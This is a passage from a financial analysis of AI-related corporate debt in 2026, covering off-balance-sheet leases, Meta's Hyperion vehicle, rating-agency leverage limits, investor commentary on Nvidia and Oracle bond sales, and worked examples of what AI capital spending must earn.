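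Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana combines these features with a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns assets and borrows against them. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl put equity into the vehicle, which took on $27 billion of debt, according to The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*. Meta will rent the campus, and the rent will service the debt. Meta's filings, quoted by Moody's, describe four-year leases that start in 2029, with rent of about $12.3 billion and options to renew for up to 20 years in total. (鲍 wrote that Meta had promised to stay for at least 20 years, but renewal is optional.) Meta also guaranteed the property's value, up to a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

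Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the threshold has dropped to $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. It would owe the $10 billion difference. If it stays, it owes more rent. Meta will quite likely have to make one of these payments, but it records neither because it cannot say which. It would avoid both only if it left and the campus had kept its value. Moody's accepts that the accounting follows the rules but warns that the reported liability will probably be too low.

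The Next Web compared such vehicles to the ones that brought down Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts. The comparison is unfair to Meta in one important respect, because Meta disclosed the leases, the guarantee and the guarantee's maximum size. Investors who read the notes to Meta's financial statements can add these obligations to its reported debt.

### Adding up the commitments

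How much to add back is less obvious, and analysts disagree. Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, reported Nikkei's finding that hidden debt had grown eightfold in four years and now exceeded the debt on the books. Other published estimates range from under $1 trillion to nearly $3 trillion:

| Estimate, all 2026 | Companies | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
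| Moody's, February | Five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | $662bn |
| Morgan Stanley via GMT8 Press, June | Hyperscalers and Nvidia | Leases not yet begun, purchase commitments | $1.80tn |
| Nikkei via Yamada, July | Five hyperscalers | Leases and purchase deals | $1.65tn |
| Moody's via Ma, July | Hyperscalers | Commitments equivalent to debt, mostly for unfinished data centres | $1.2tn |
| Goldman Sachs via 鲍, August | Hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | About $1tn |
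| Morgan Stanley via Axios, August | Hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet begun, purchase commitments | $2.8tn |

The estimates for leases alone are fairly close, allowing for their different dates, and show fast growth. The estimates differ mostly in purchase commitments. Alphabet's purchase commitments reached $707 billion in the latest quarter that Morgan Stanley examined, compared with $72.5 billion for 2025, so a single company can change the total substantially.

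Adding purchase commitments to leases is a sound way to measure future payments, but it is misleading as a measure of debt. Borrowed money has already been spent, whereas a purchase commitment will bring in goods that the buyer can use or sell. Much of the committed spending is also part of next year's capital expenditure, so adding Morgan Stanley's purchase commitments to Goldman's $1.1 trillion spending forecast counts many of the same chips twice.

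Chipmakers' commitments should not be added to their customers' either. If Alder orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of parts to make them, the commitments add up to $13 billion. But Alder will pay only $10 billion, and Nvidia will pay its suppliers out of that. This double counting is limited in the June estimate, because Nvidia's commitments were $119 billion, or 12% of the $982 billion. Leaving them out brings ZeroHedge's $1.8 trillion down to about $1.7 trillion. The August total also includes Broadcom, so it may contain more double counting.

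A worse error is to add up overlapping figures for a special-purpose vehicle. Hyperion has $27 billion of debt, $12.3 billion of initial rent and a guarantee of up to $28 billion. These add up to more than $67 billion, but the rent helps to repay the debt, and the guarantee matters only if Meta stops paying rent. A careful analyst would use only the figure that suits the question.

Lease totals also overstate debt because they add up rent over many years without discounting it. If Alder agrees to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years, the total commitment is $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% the liability on the day the lease starts is $10.4 billion. Moody's gives the same warning about its own calculation, which puts leases not yet begun at 113% of the hyperscalers' adjusted debt.

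These corrections weaken the claim that the industry has $1.8 trillion of hidden debt, but they do not resolve ZeroHedge's concern. Whether a heavy spender like Alder is a safe borrower depends largely on whether it can stop building, and these commitments are the best available evidence that the hyperscalers cannot stop quickly. Axios pointed out that they could in theory renegotiate the contracts, but a supplier would be most willing to do so when other buyers were waiting for its chips, and few would be waiting in a slump. Leased data centres reduce flexibility further, since a tenant cannot sell them or use them as collateral.

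### How one customer's trouble could spread

The hyperscalers can partly answer concerns about the $1.8 trillion by pointing to their contracted future sales, which GMT8 Press puts above $2 trillion. But a few large, long contracts make up much of that total, and some of the customers are young companies. ABF Journal noted that OpenAI had made deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars with hyperscalers when its revenue was reportedly in the tens of billions. If a customer of that size could not pay, several cloud companies would lose income at once and still owe rent and chip payments for the capacity they had built for it.

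The parties to these deals can be closely connected, as in the $35 billion private loan that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed for Anthropic in June. Anthropic, an AI developer, uses the money to buy Google chips that Broadcom makes, and Broadcom supports the vehicle that borrows the money. Google owns 14% of Anthropic. Morgan Stanley arranged the deal and lent to investors who took part. Some of the money in such deals comes from retirees, because Apollo's insurance company, Athene, sells annuities and invests part of the proceeds in AI vehicles.

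If Anthropic's income fell far short, the lenders would turn to the chips and to Broadcom's support. Broadcom could lose money on its promise and orders for new chips in the same year, while Google lost a customer and part of the value of its stake. The chips would make poor security, since other AI companies would probably be cutting their orders too. (Nvidia has since given guarantees of its own for customers' debts.)

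BIS also says that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles, so trouble refinancing a vehicle could reach the banks. It adds that private credit funds might all pull back together, which would leave sound projects as well as bad ones without money. Axios notes that suppliers and developers borrow against the hyperscalers' promises, so a cancelled order could hurt lenders who never dealt with the hyperscaler.

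ZeroHedge's account of the mechanism is persuasive, but the damage depends on who ultimately has to cover the losses. If Alphabet has guaranteed a vehicle's debt, Alphabet's shareholders would have a bad quarter and the vehicle's lenders would still be repaid. A default could follow if the loss falls on a vehicle whose only tenant has failed, or on a supplier that borrowed heavily to expand. The sector-wide totals don't separate these cases.

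### What leverage of 1.8 means for a highly rated company

Lenders had noticed the borrowing before ZeroHedge wrote about it. The site claims that the market had not fully priced in the risks, but it also reports Morgan Stanley's finding that hyperscaler spreads had drifted from levels typical of AA-rated companies to those typical of A-rated ones. Hyperscalers' borrowing costs had therefore risen noticeably, though spreads were still far from distressed levels.

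The rating agencies took a similar view over the summer. Moody's said the hyperscalers had some of the strongest balance sheets of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings were not at imminent risk, Ma reported. These ratings suggest a low risk of default, but they depend partly on how the agencies calculate leverage. Moody's and Fitch exclude leases from their ratios until the leases begin, according to 鲍, while S&P includes those it considers similar to debt. Moody's has said it may adjust its figures when it thinks a reported liability is too low.

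S&P's limits for individual companies are more informative than a sector average. Nangle (2026) explains in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* that Microsoft's debt and similar commitments can reach only about one year of EBITDA before its AAA rating comes under threat, while Oracle, rated BBB-, can go to about 4.5 times EBITDA. Leverage of 1.8 times EBITDA would be too high for Microsoft to keep its rating but well within Oracle's limit. Amazon was on course to exceed its limit by 2027 unless its earnings rose faster or its spending slowed, and Alphabet had the most room. Nangle thought a fall from AA to the upper end of the single-A range would do Amazon little harm, whereas Oracle would lose its investment-grade rating if it were downgraded one step.

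The usual defence of the hyperscalers, that 1.8 is low by the standards of ordinary companies, is therefore right about their ability to repay. It is weaker for their ratings, which depend on keeping debt far below ordinary levels, and it relies on earnings that have yet to arrive. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate in 2028 while spending growth slows. According to Nangle, S&P has to assume that the investments will pay off because the companies do not publish their returns on AI.

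By October, S&P was less sure it could see all the commitments. Mark Habib, its global head for digital infrastructure, told a roundtable that hyperscalers sometimes guarantee a large data centre or support a smaller AI company, and that some of these obligations may be missing from their disclosures. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he had no estimate of their size. Habib saw no need to change ratings at that point and said the main risk to them was disappointing profits.

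## 24/7 Wall St. and The Motley Fool on strong and weak borrowers

Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating by taking on a debt that would barely affect Microsoft, and ZeroHedge's sector totals don't show that difference. Writers at 24/7 Wall St. and The Motley Fool, two websites for private investors, gave it more attention. Rich Duprey and Daniel Sparks both thought Nvidia's own bonds were safe, but they saw the danger in different places. A third writer, Reuben Gregg Brewer, was more pessimistic than either. Both sites promote stock picks. 24/7 Wall St. advertised a list of ten AI stocks inside Duprey's article. The Motley Fool, which sells a stock-picking service, disclosed under Sparks's article that it owned and recommended Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle, though Sparks held none of the shares he discussed.

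### Where the three writers part

Duprey argued on 19 June, in *Nvidia Joins the Debt-Fueled Infrastructure Race. Is This AI's Next Bubble Risk?*, that Nvidia's borrowing was harmless in itself. He worried that the use of AI might grow too slowly to justify the hyperscalers' spending, which was on course to exceed $750 billion in 2026 and reach about $870 billion in 2027. In that case, debts across the industry would become harder to carry, and Nvidia would eventually lose orders. Companies that sold little besides AI computing had the least margin for error.

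Duprey described the sale as "planned", although Nvidia had priced the bonds four days earlier and closed the sale the day before. His figure for Nvidia's long-term debt, $7.47 billion, therefore leaves out the new bonds. Including them brings the total to about $32.4 billion. That is still only 27% of the $119.1 billion of free cash flow he counted over the previous year, so his verdict on Nvidia still holds.

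Sparks's 17 June article for The Motley Fool, *Nvidia Just Raised $25 Billion in Debt*, presented the sale as a way to lock in cheap long-term money and keep room for payouts and investments. Three days later, in *Nvidia, Oracle, and Now SpaceX Are Borrowing Billions Amid the AI Boom*, Sparks (2026) ranked the borrowers. He considered Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet financially secure because their businesses easily cover the interest. He thought Oracle looked stretched because it spends far more cash than it takes in, despite reporting profits. SpaceX worried him most because it loses money and would probably use a bond sale to replace a loan due in 2027. He did not see the borrowing trend on its own as a warning, but advised readers to watch the "cash-burners" more closely than the "cash machines".

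That division is not clear-cut, because S&P expected negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all the hyperscalers, including Amazon and Alphabet. Unlike SpaceX, they could slow their spending and live on what their existing businesses earn, so Sparks's ranking is sound as long as their leases and chip orders let them cut back.

Brewer, in a July article for The Motley Fool that also ran on Nasdaq.com, judged that a bubble was likely and placed it late in the euphoria stage. Brewer was therefore also forecasting profit-taking and panic, which come next in Kindleberger's outline.

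If AI demand grew at half the expected rate and every large company still paid its lenders on time, Duprey's fear would have come true and Sparks's ranking would have held up. Whether Brewer was right would depend mostly on share prices.

Share prices do give Brewer some support. In *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, an analysis for the brokerage LPL, Shipp and Beale (2026) wrote the same month that investors had tended to buy first and "ask questions later" with companies that gain from AI spending. They added that enthusiasm had cooled since the start of July. That could be the end of euphoria or an ordinary pause after the S&P 500 rose 15% in three months.

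The bond market fits his diagnosis less well. Spreads narrow in a lending euphoria, but by May PIMCO had noticed that hyperscalers' bonds were doing worse than other investment-grade bonds, and that investors wanted noticeably more compensation for lending to them for 30 years instead of ten. Private credit looks more like a euphoria, since AI borrowers there paid about the same as other borrowers.

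Shareholders and lenders can disagree in this way without either being irrational. PIMCO's *What Would the Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending* uses a theory by the economist Robert Merton, who treated a company's shares as a claim on whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Take a company with assets worth $150 billion and debts of $100 billion. It makes a bet that leaves the assets worth either $230 billion or $70 billion, with equal chances. The average is still $150 billion, but the two groups fare differently:

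shareholders: (130 + 0) ÷ 2 = $65 billion, up from $50 billion

lenders: (100 + 70) ÷ 2 = $85 billion, down from $100 billion

The bet moves $15 billion from lenders to shareholders before its outcome is known. The effect is tiny at a company like Nvidia, whose debts are a small fraction of its value, and much larger at a heavily indebted one. A rising share price is therefore poor evidence that a company's bonds are safe, and readers of stock-picking sites mostly see the shareholders' side.

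### The PIMCO analysis behind Duprey's figures

Duprey cited PIMCO for the claim that hyperscalers entered the boom from a position of strength, but he did not name the document. The most likely source is *AI Credit Expansion*, which PIMCO published on 22 May. It gives the same $870 billion as Duprey for 2027 but nearly $690 billion for 2026, so his 2026 figure of $750 billion must come from elsewhere. Analysts had been raising their forecasts quickly, and by mid-June Goldman Sachs put the consensus at $770 billion.

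Combining an old forecast for 2027 with a newer one for 2026 makes the boom seem to be slowing. Spending would rise by 26% in 2027 on PIMCO's numbers, compared with 16% on Duprey's. Goldman's own forecast for 2027, circulating in June, was $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. If that is more accurate, AI demand has to meet a considerably higher standard than the one Duprey set.

He also wrote that free cash flow alone could no longer pay for the buildout, though he presumably meant cash from operations. The hyperscalers' operating cash was still expected to cover their capital expenditure, but only just. PIMCO expected capital expenditure to take 94% of it in both years, up from 40% in 2023, while the Goldman note that Axios quoted put the 2026 share at 100%. The companies would have almost nothing left for dividends and buybacks unless they borrowed or sold shares.

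PIMCO had grounds for its reassurance, since four of the five hyperscalers had net leverage barely above zero and technology was still the least indebted sector in the US investment-grade market. But Duprey passed over its warning about circular financing, in which suppliers fund or guarantee customers who then buy their products. PIMCO distinguished the demand this creates from demand by businesses that pay for AI because it makes them more productive. That part of the analysis matters most for Duprey's conclusion, because he told readers to watch whether AI demand keeps growing fast enough. If suppliers are paying for part of that demand, orders could keep growing for some time after real demand has fallen short.

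A second PIMCO article may have influenced Duprey. *Investment Discipline Amid the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives reprinted in early June, contrasts hyperscalers with loss-making tenants that depend on a single AI application. Duprey similarly wrote that a cloud provider built almost entirely around AI has less margin for error than Amazon or Microsoft. PIMCO recommends carefully secured AI loans in the article and invests in bonds for its clients, so it has a commercial reason to present the risk as manageable for lenders who choose well.

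### Strong borrowers with weak customers

The strength of the largest borrowers reassured both Duprey and Sparks. It mostly justifies confidence in those companies' bonds, but it is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole has not borrowed too much, because some of those companies' income comes from customers that are not financially strong.

Alder, the invented cloud company, collects $72 billion a year before paying its lenders. Suppose a quarter of that comes from Birch, an AI developer that must raise new capital every year, and one year investors refuse to provide it. Alder loses $18 billion, but its remaining $54 billion still covers the $7 billion it owes in interest and principal, so its bondholders get paid. Because it now has idle computing capacity, Alder cuts its building programme from $100 billion to $50 billion, and its chip supplier loses the orders. Rowan, a small cloud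 company that rented all its capacity to Birch, defaults. An analyst who had studied only Alder's accounts would have judged Alder correctly but missed the supplier's lost orders and Rowan's default.

Anthropic shows how large such a customer can be. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, citing the company's filing for a share sale, that it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter it had made an operating profit of $974 million. The loss was about 3% of revenue, which is small for a company growing this fast. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the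 end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $81 billion.

Anthropic must therefore keep growing just to pay for computing it has already ordered. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* for 24/7 Wall St., pointed out that the company had warned in a filing that its growth might slow sharply. Ehsan added that Amazon and Alphabet both have billions at stake in Anthropic. Sparks ranked both among his three strongest borrowers. His ranking mentions Anthropic only as a customer whose contract might help SpaceX.

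*Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'* (Paoli, 2025) reports the views of Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, on what would happen if a customer such as OpenAI failed. In December 2025, Boloor expected a substantial "snowball effect", but thought the larger technology companies would come through with little damage and that companies which relied on OpenAI's business, such as Oracle, might not. This ranking is similar to Sparks's.

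But a ranking of well-known companies covers only part of the lending. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, tried to map the rest in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* He counted these debts:

| Type of AI debt | Hepp's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520bn |
| Loans for particular data centres and projects | $250bn |
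| Private credit | $200bn |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn |
| Specialist computing firms' loans secured on chips and other assets | $35bn |
| Total | $1,065bn |

The private credit figure is his own guess at a market with little public data. Even so, about half the total lies outside the hyperscalers' bonds, in debt that Sparks's article would not lead a reader to consider. Some of it belongs to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing power.

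Hepp mainly argues that these debts are legally separate but may depend on the same money. A pension fund might own hyperscaler shares, a stake in a data centre fund and a stake in a private credit fund that lends to neoclouds. If all three rely on payments from a few AI developers, they share the same risk, and the pension fund is less diversified than it may think.

Hepp then estimated that a severe loss of confidence would erase $10 trillion to $14 trillion of AI-linked shares' value and cost lenders $60 billion to $140 billion, or roughly 6% to 13% of the debt he counted. These figures come from a stress test with assumed shocks, and he assigned them no probabilities. In that scenario, strong companies' bonds would likely suffer mainly price declines, while the permanent losses would fall on private credit funds and their investors, chiefly pension plans and endowments. Banks mostly hold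 safer claims, so he did not expect a repeat of 2008. He thought the losses might emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and quiet restructurings.

Lenders to a data centre may also not be repaid on time even if its tenant is strong. In its June article, PIMCO described developers using five-year debt to finance data centres leased to hyperscalers for 20 years. Even if the tenant is certain to pay its rent throughout the lease, the developer has to find new lenders in year five, whatever the market is like. PIMCO thought hundreds of billions of dollars might need refinancing in 2030 because so many borrowers had chosen five-year terms.

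Sparks was right that the weaker borrowers deserve more attention, but his list is too short, and he judges each company's income as if it didn't depend on the finances of the others on the list. Duprey connects them, ending with a warning that trouble elsewhere in the industry could spread to Nvidia. His warning concerns Nvidia's sales more than its bonds.

### Dot-com companies, telecom carriers and railways

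Duprey also found the comparison with the dot-com era reassuring. He wrote that many dot-com companies borrowed heavily before they had proved that their businesses worked, while today's hyperscalers are already profitable.

In December 2025, Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, had compared the same two periods and come to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought debt made the AI boom more dangerous than the dot-com boom. Internet companies in the 1990s did not have much debt, he said, because they raised money from venture capitalists and by selling shares. Paoli reports that Zandi found big technology companies were now issuing more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. Zandi did not think debt would cause the AI companies' downfall, but he expected it to become a problem quickly if they disappointed investors and their shares fell.

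Zandi is right about the internet companies. Duprey seems to have lumped them together with the telecom carriers, which did borrow heavily and which PIMCO had used for its own comparison. When the online shops of 2000 failed, the losses fell mostly on shareholders. The carriers' failures also hurt bondholders, whose experience is a much better guide to what AI lenders could face.

US telecom companies issued more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to Quartz (2026), and spent the money on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but their plans relied on a claim, partly traceable to the carrier WorldCom, that it was doubling every 100 days. Over three years, traffic would grow eightfold at the actual rate and nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate. Eightfold growth is fast by normal standards, but it still left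 most of the new capacity without customers.

WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with $41 billion of debt, and its bondholders eventually got 35.7 cents on the dollar, paid in bonds and shares of its successor. Quartz reports that bond investors across the sector recovered just over 20% of what they had put in.

The largest AI borrowers are far stronger financially than those carriers were. Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers to have $433 billion of debt and $577 billion of operating cash flow in 2025, so nine months of that cash flow would have covered the debt. Many of the failed carriers never made a profit. PIMCO also found that shareholders had been stricter this time, rewarding companies with a believable plan for earning back their investment and punishing those without one.

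Among the weaker borrowers, Quartz thought Oracle looked more like an old telecom company than like its fellow hyperscalers, and it put the neoclouds in a different class of risk altogether. Quartz also wrote that the telecom bust began with wrong forecasts of demand, not weak balance sheets, even though it said the carriers had no cushion. Both can be true, because the forecasts produced the losses and thin balance sheets turned those losses into defaults. AI companies could misjudge demand on the same scale, but the hyperscalers have stronger balance sheets and would mostly avoid default.

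Another parallel is that suppliers extend credit to their customers. Telecom equipment makers lent their customers, the carriers, money to buy more equipment, which brought sales forward and made demand look more durable than it was. When the carriers failed, the equipment makers lost both the customers and the loans. Nvidia has likewise been giving its customers more credit, and has since guaranteed some of their debts.

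Duprey also mentioned railways, as an industry that needed enormous investment before it turned a profit. Like the carriers, the railways borrowed to build. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) lists them as an encouraging precedent. PIMCO is less optimistic, because a railway investor could be right about the technology and still lose money by investing too early.

Railways and fibre lasted, which gave lenders an advantage they lack with AI. A bankrupt railway's new owner could run trains on the same track for decades, and the fibre that ruined its first owners later became indispensable. Data centre buildings and power connections may last as well, but the chips will not. George Calhoun of the Stevens Institute of Technology warned in Paoli's article that newer chips could make much of the hardware uncompetitive before its owners had finished paying for it. Research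 Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable* reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip in heavy demand in 2024, fell from a peak near $8 that year to below $1 in early 2026. If AI demand arrives five years late, lenders with a claim on today's chips will have very little to sell. PIMCO's June article advises lenders to assume that the equipment will be worth nothing at the end of a loan.

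### What $750 billion of spending must earn

Duprey's central question, whether demand can justify the spending, has a rough numerical answer. It requires three assumptions.

- **Asset life.** The equipment earns money for five years and is then worthless. Hyperscalers spread the cost of servers over five to six years in their accounts.
- **Margin.** Out of each dollar of revenue, 60 cents remain after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment. Shipp and Beale's figures imply about 48 cents for the three biggest cloud businesses in 2025, and about 67 cents in 2030 if analysts' forecasts come true.
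- **Return.** Investors want 10% a year on the money they have not yet got back.

The cash needed each year is then the same as the yearly payment on a five-year loan of $750 billion at 10%:

750 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $198 billion

Running costs take 40% of revenue, so the revenue needed is higher:

198 ÷ 0.60 = $330 billion a year, for five years

The result is fairly sensitive to the assumptions, and above all to how long the equipment lasts:

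| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $330bn |
| A quarter of the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $284bn |
| Return of 5% | $289bn |
| Margin of 50% | $396bn |
| Asset life of three years | $503bn |

Two investors made similar calculations and got results close to the first row. David Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, doubled the same $750 billion to get $1.5 trillion of lifetime revenue, assuming that cloud companies and AI developers together keep a 50% margin. Over five years, that is $300 billion a year. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz used a lower spending figure, $431 billion, with a five-year life, a 60% margin and 5% borrowing costs, and got $180 billion a year. Scaled to $750 billion of spending, his result is $313 billion.

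Current revenue is much lower than this but rising very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, had a combined run rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). In late November, Michael Parekh's newsletter put Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion, for a total of about $151 billion, or 46% of the $330 billion. Tunguz had put all current AI revenue at $35 billion and concluded that lenders were counting on fivefold growth in five years, but revenue at these two developers alone has since passed four times his figure.

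The 46% is only a rough guide, and it errs in both directions. It leaves out everything other companies earn from AI, including Google's and Microsoft's own products and any improvement in Meta's advertising. Some of the $750 billion will also go on ordinary cloud computing. Shipp and Beale put AI's share of capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at 60% to 75% in 2025, and applying that share here would bring the target down to between $200 billion and $250 billion. On the other hand, the $330 billion is what data centre owners must receive, and AI developers do not pass on all their income. If they spend 70 cents of each dollar on computing, only $106 billion of the $151 billion reaches the data centres. (Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the developers' would not fix this, because it would count the same money twice.)

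The more serious difficulty is that $750 billion is only one year's spending. The hyperscalers spent about $380 billion in 2025, and Duprey expected $870 billion in 2027. Under the same assumptions, each year's equipment needs its own revenue:

2025: $167 billion

2026: $330 billion

2027: $383 billion

By 2028 all of it would be in use at once and would need to bring in $880 billion a year. Counting only AI's share lowers that to between $530 billion and $660 billion. The two developers' combined revenue grew about fivefold in 2026, and two more doublings would take it to about $600 billion. So the spending could pay for itself on time, but only if growth stays close to the fastest that companies of this size have ever managed. Cahn, who has been asking since 2023 where the revenue will come from, conceded that AI coding tools had made the path to it clearer. But his estimate of the revenue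 needed has risen from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

Even a moderate shortfall in revenue could hurt returns. Shipp and Beale modelled the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which had about $278 billion of revenue in 2025. Analysts' forecasts imply growth of 34% a year, which would take revenue to $1.2 trillion by 2030 and give a yearly return of 17% on the capital invested. If revenue grows by 22% a year instead, the return drops to 8.7%. In the worst of the four scenarios, revenue grows by almost 18% a year and more than doubles, to about $630 billion, but the return falls to 4.7%. That is below the cost of capital, because the companies cannot cut the fixed costs of capacity they built for customers who did not come.

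In that last case, shareholders would regret the investment, but lenders to the three companies would probably still be repaid. An operating margin of 17.5% on $630 billion of revenue leaves about $110 billion of profit a year from cloud computing, before counting search, shopping or office software. A neocloud that had borrowed based on the same forecasts would face the same idle capacity and have no other business to repay its lenders from.

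## Oracle's plan to raise up to $50 billion

Oracle falls between the richest hyperscalers and the neoclouds. It still earns good profits from the database software it has sold to large organisations for decades, but it is building AI data centres much faster than those profits can pay for, so Sparks ranked it below Amazon and Alphabet but above SpaceX. Oracle announced its plan to raise up to $50 billion more than four months before Nvidia's bond sale, and sold all the bonds in the plan within days. June commentary nonetheless presented the two together, as if they belonged to the same rush.

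### What Oracle planned and what it raised

On Sunday 1 February, Oracle (2026) announced that it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year. The money would pay for computing capacity that customers, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, had already contracted to use. About half would come from a single bond sale. The rest would come from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares, and an at-the-market programme, which lets a company sell new ordinary shares gradually at the day's market price.

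| Part of the plan | Amount raised | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $25bn | February 2026 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5bn | February 2026 |
| New ordinary shares | $20bn | June to August 2026 |
| Total | $50bn | |

For weeks before the announcement, Oracle's bonds had traded like junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. The sale still drew record demand, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America's analysts attributed the demand to Oracle's stated limit on borrowing, because investors now knew how much debt Oracle would sell and when.

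Shareholders were less pleased, and Oracle's shares closed 2.5% lower that Monday. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) mentions another reason for their concern, a press report that Nvidia might back away from a planned investment in OpenAI. On the day it sold $25 billion of bonds, Oracle responded that it was "highly confident" OpenAI, its customer, could raise funds and meet its commitments.

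In June, Oracle (2026) said it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, which runs from June 2026 to May 2027. That figure includes the same $20 billion of ordinary shares as the earlier plan, so the two plans total $70 billion, of which about $20 billion is still to come. Oracle did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so it will probably borrow much of the remaining $20 billion between January and May 2027.

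### Cash flow and debt

Oracle's accounts show how quickly the building programme outgrew the company's income:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.4bn | $67.4bn | $19.3bn |
| Operating cash flow | $20.8bn | $32.0bn | $23.1bn |
| Capital expenditure | $21.2bn | $55.7bn | $28.5bn |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4bn | −$23.7bn | −$5.4bn |
| Debt at end of period | $92.6bn | $129.5bn | $125.3bn |
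| Cash at end of period | $10.8bn | $31.3bn | $36.4bn |

EBITDA came to $29.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which gives gross leverage of:

129.5 ÷ 29.9 = 4.3

By the end of August, Oracle had repaid $4.2 billion of debt and its yearly earnings had grown to about $34 billion, which reduced its leverage to 3.7. Selling shares instead of bonds made this improvement possible.

The latest quarter's free cash flow is harder to interpret because about $11.4 billion of the operating cash came from customers who paid far in advance. Oracle says these prepayments have a "significant financing component", which means the customers are in effect lending Oracle money and will be repaid in computing. Without the prepayments, free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion, worse than in any quarter of fiscal 2026. But that figure is too harsh, because it still counts spending on some chips that Oracle might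 not have bought without the prepayments.

### How Oracle spends before it is paid

A typical large AI contract runs through four steps:

1. A customer agrees to rent computing power for several years. Oracle adds the price to its "remaining performance obligations", the contracted revenue it has yet to earn. These stood at $664 billion at the end of August, or almost ten times its revenue for fiscal 2026.
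2. Oracle secures a building and electricity, often by signing a long lease with a developer who borrows to build. It has $288 billion of data centre leases that have not yet begun, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026).
3. Oracle buys the chips and installs them.
4. The customer starts using the computers and pays for them over the life of the contract.

In some of Oracle's newer contracts, the customer pays for the chips up front or supplies its own. By June these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an Oracle executive named Kehring described this as "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements". These contracts let Oracle expand without borrowing for every chip, although it still has to provide the building.

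The contracts are also highly concentrated. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) cites an S&P estimate that OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion Oracle had under contract in May. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of the August total at about 45%. Both figures imply that OpenAI has promised Oracle roughly $300 billion.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about $50 billion at the end of November, as 东方财富网's *甲骨文股价跌5.8% 因OpenAI据报未达第四季度内部营收目标* (2026) relayed. It had barely grown in two months and was almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target. A newsletter's estimate of about $70 billion, used earlier to judge AI revenue, now looks too high. If OpenAI had to pay Oracle evenly over ten years, it would owe $30 billion a year, or 60% of that revenue. Over five years, it would owe $60 billion a year, which is more than its entire revenue. OpenAI also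 has other suppliers to pay, so it can keep its promise only if it grows a great deal or investors keep giving it money.

### If a large customer pays late or leaves

Suppose an invented customer, Hazel, agrees to pay Oracle $10 billion a year for five years. Oracle borrows $25 billion at 5% to buy the chips. It also leases a building for 15 years at $1.5 billion a year, and spends another $1.5 billion a year on electricity and staff. With interest of $1.25 billion, Oracle's yearly costs are $4.25 billion:

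10 − 4.25 = $5.75 billion left each year

After five years Oracle has collected $28.75 billion, repays the $25 billion and keeps $3.75 billion.

If Hazel pays its first bill a year late, Oracle has to find $4.25 billion elsewhere in the meantime. Borrowing that much for a year costs about $0.2 billion, so the contract is still profitable. Late payment is dangerous mainly if lenders won't lend at that moment, or if several customers pay late at the same time.

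Now suppose Hazel leaves after two years and never pays the rest. The outcome depends on what new tenants will pay for two-year-old chips:

| What happens | Oracle's position after five years, with the $25bn repaid |
|---|---|
| Hazel stays and pays in full | $3.75bn gain |
| Hazel leaves, new tenants pay $12bn a year | $9.75bn gain |
| Hazel leaves, new tenants pay $6bn a year | $8.25bn loss |

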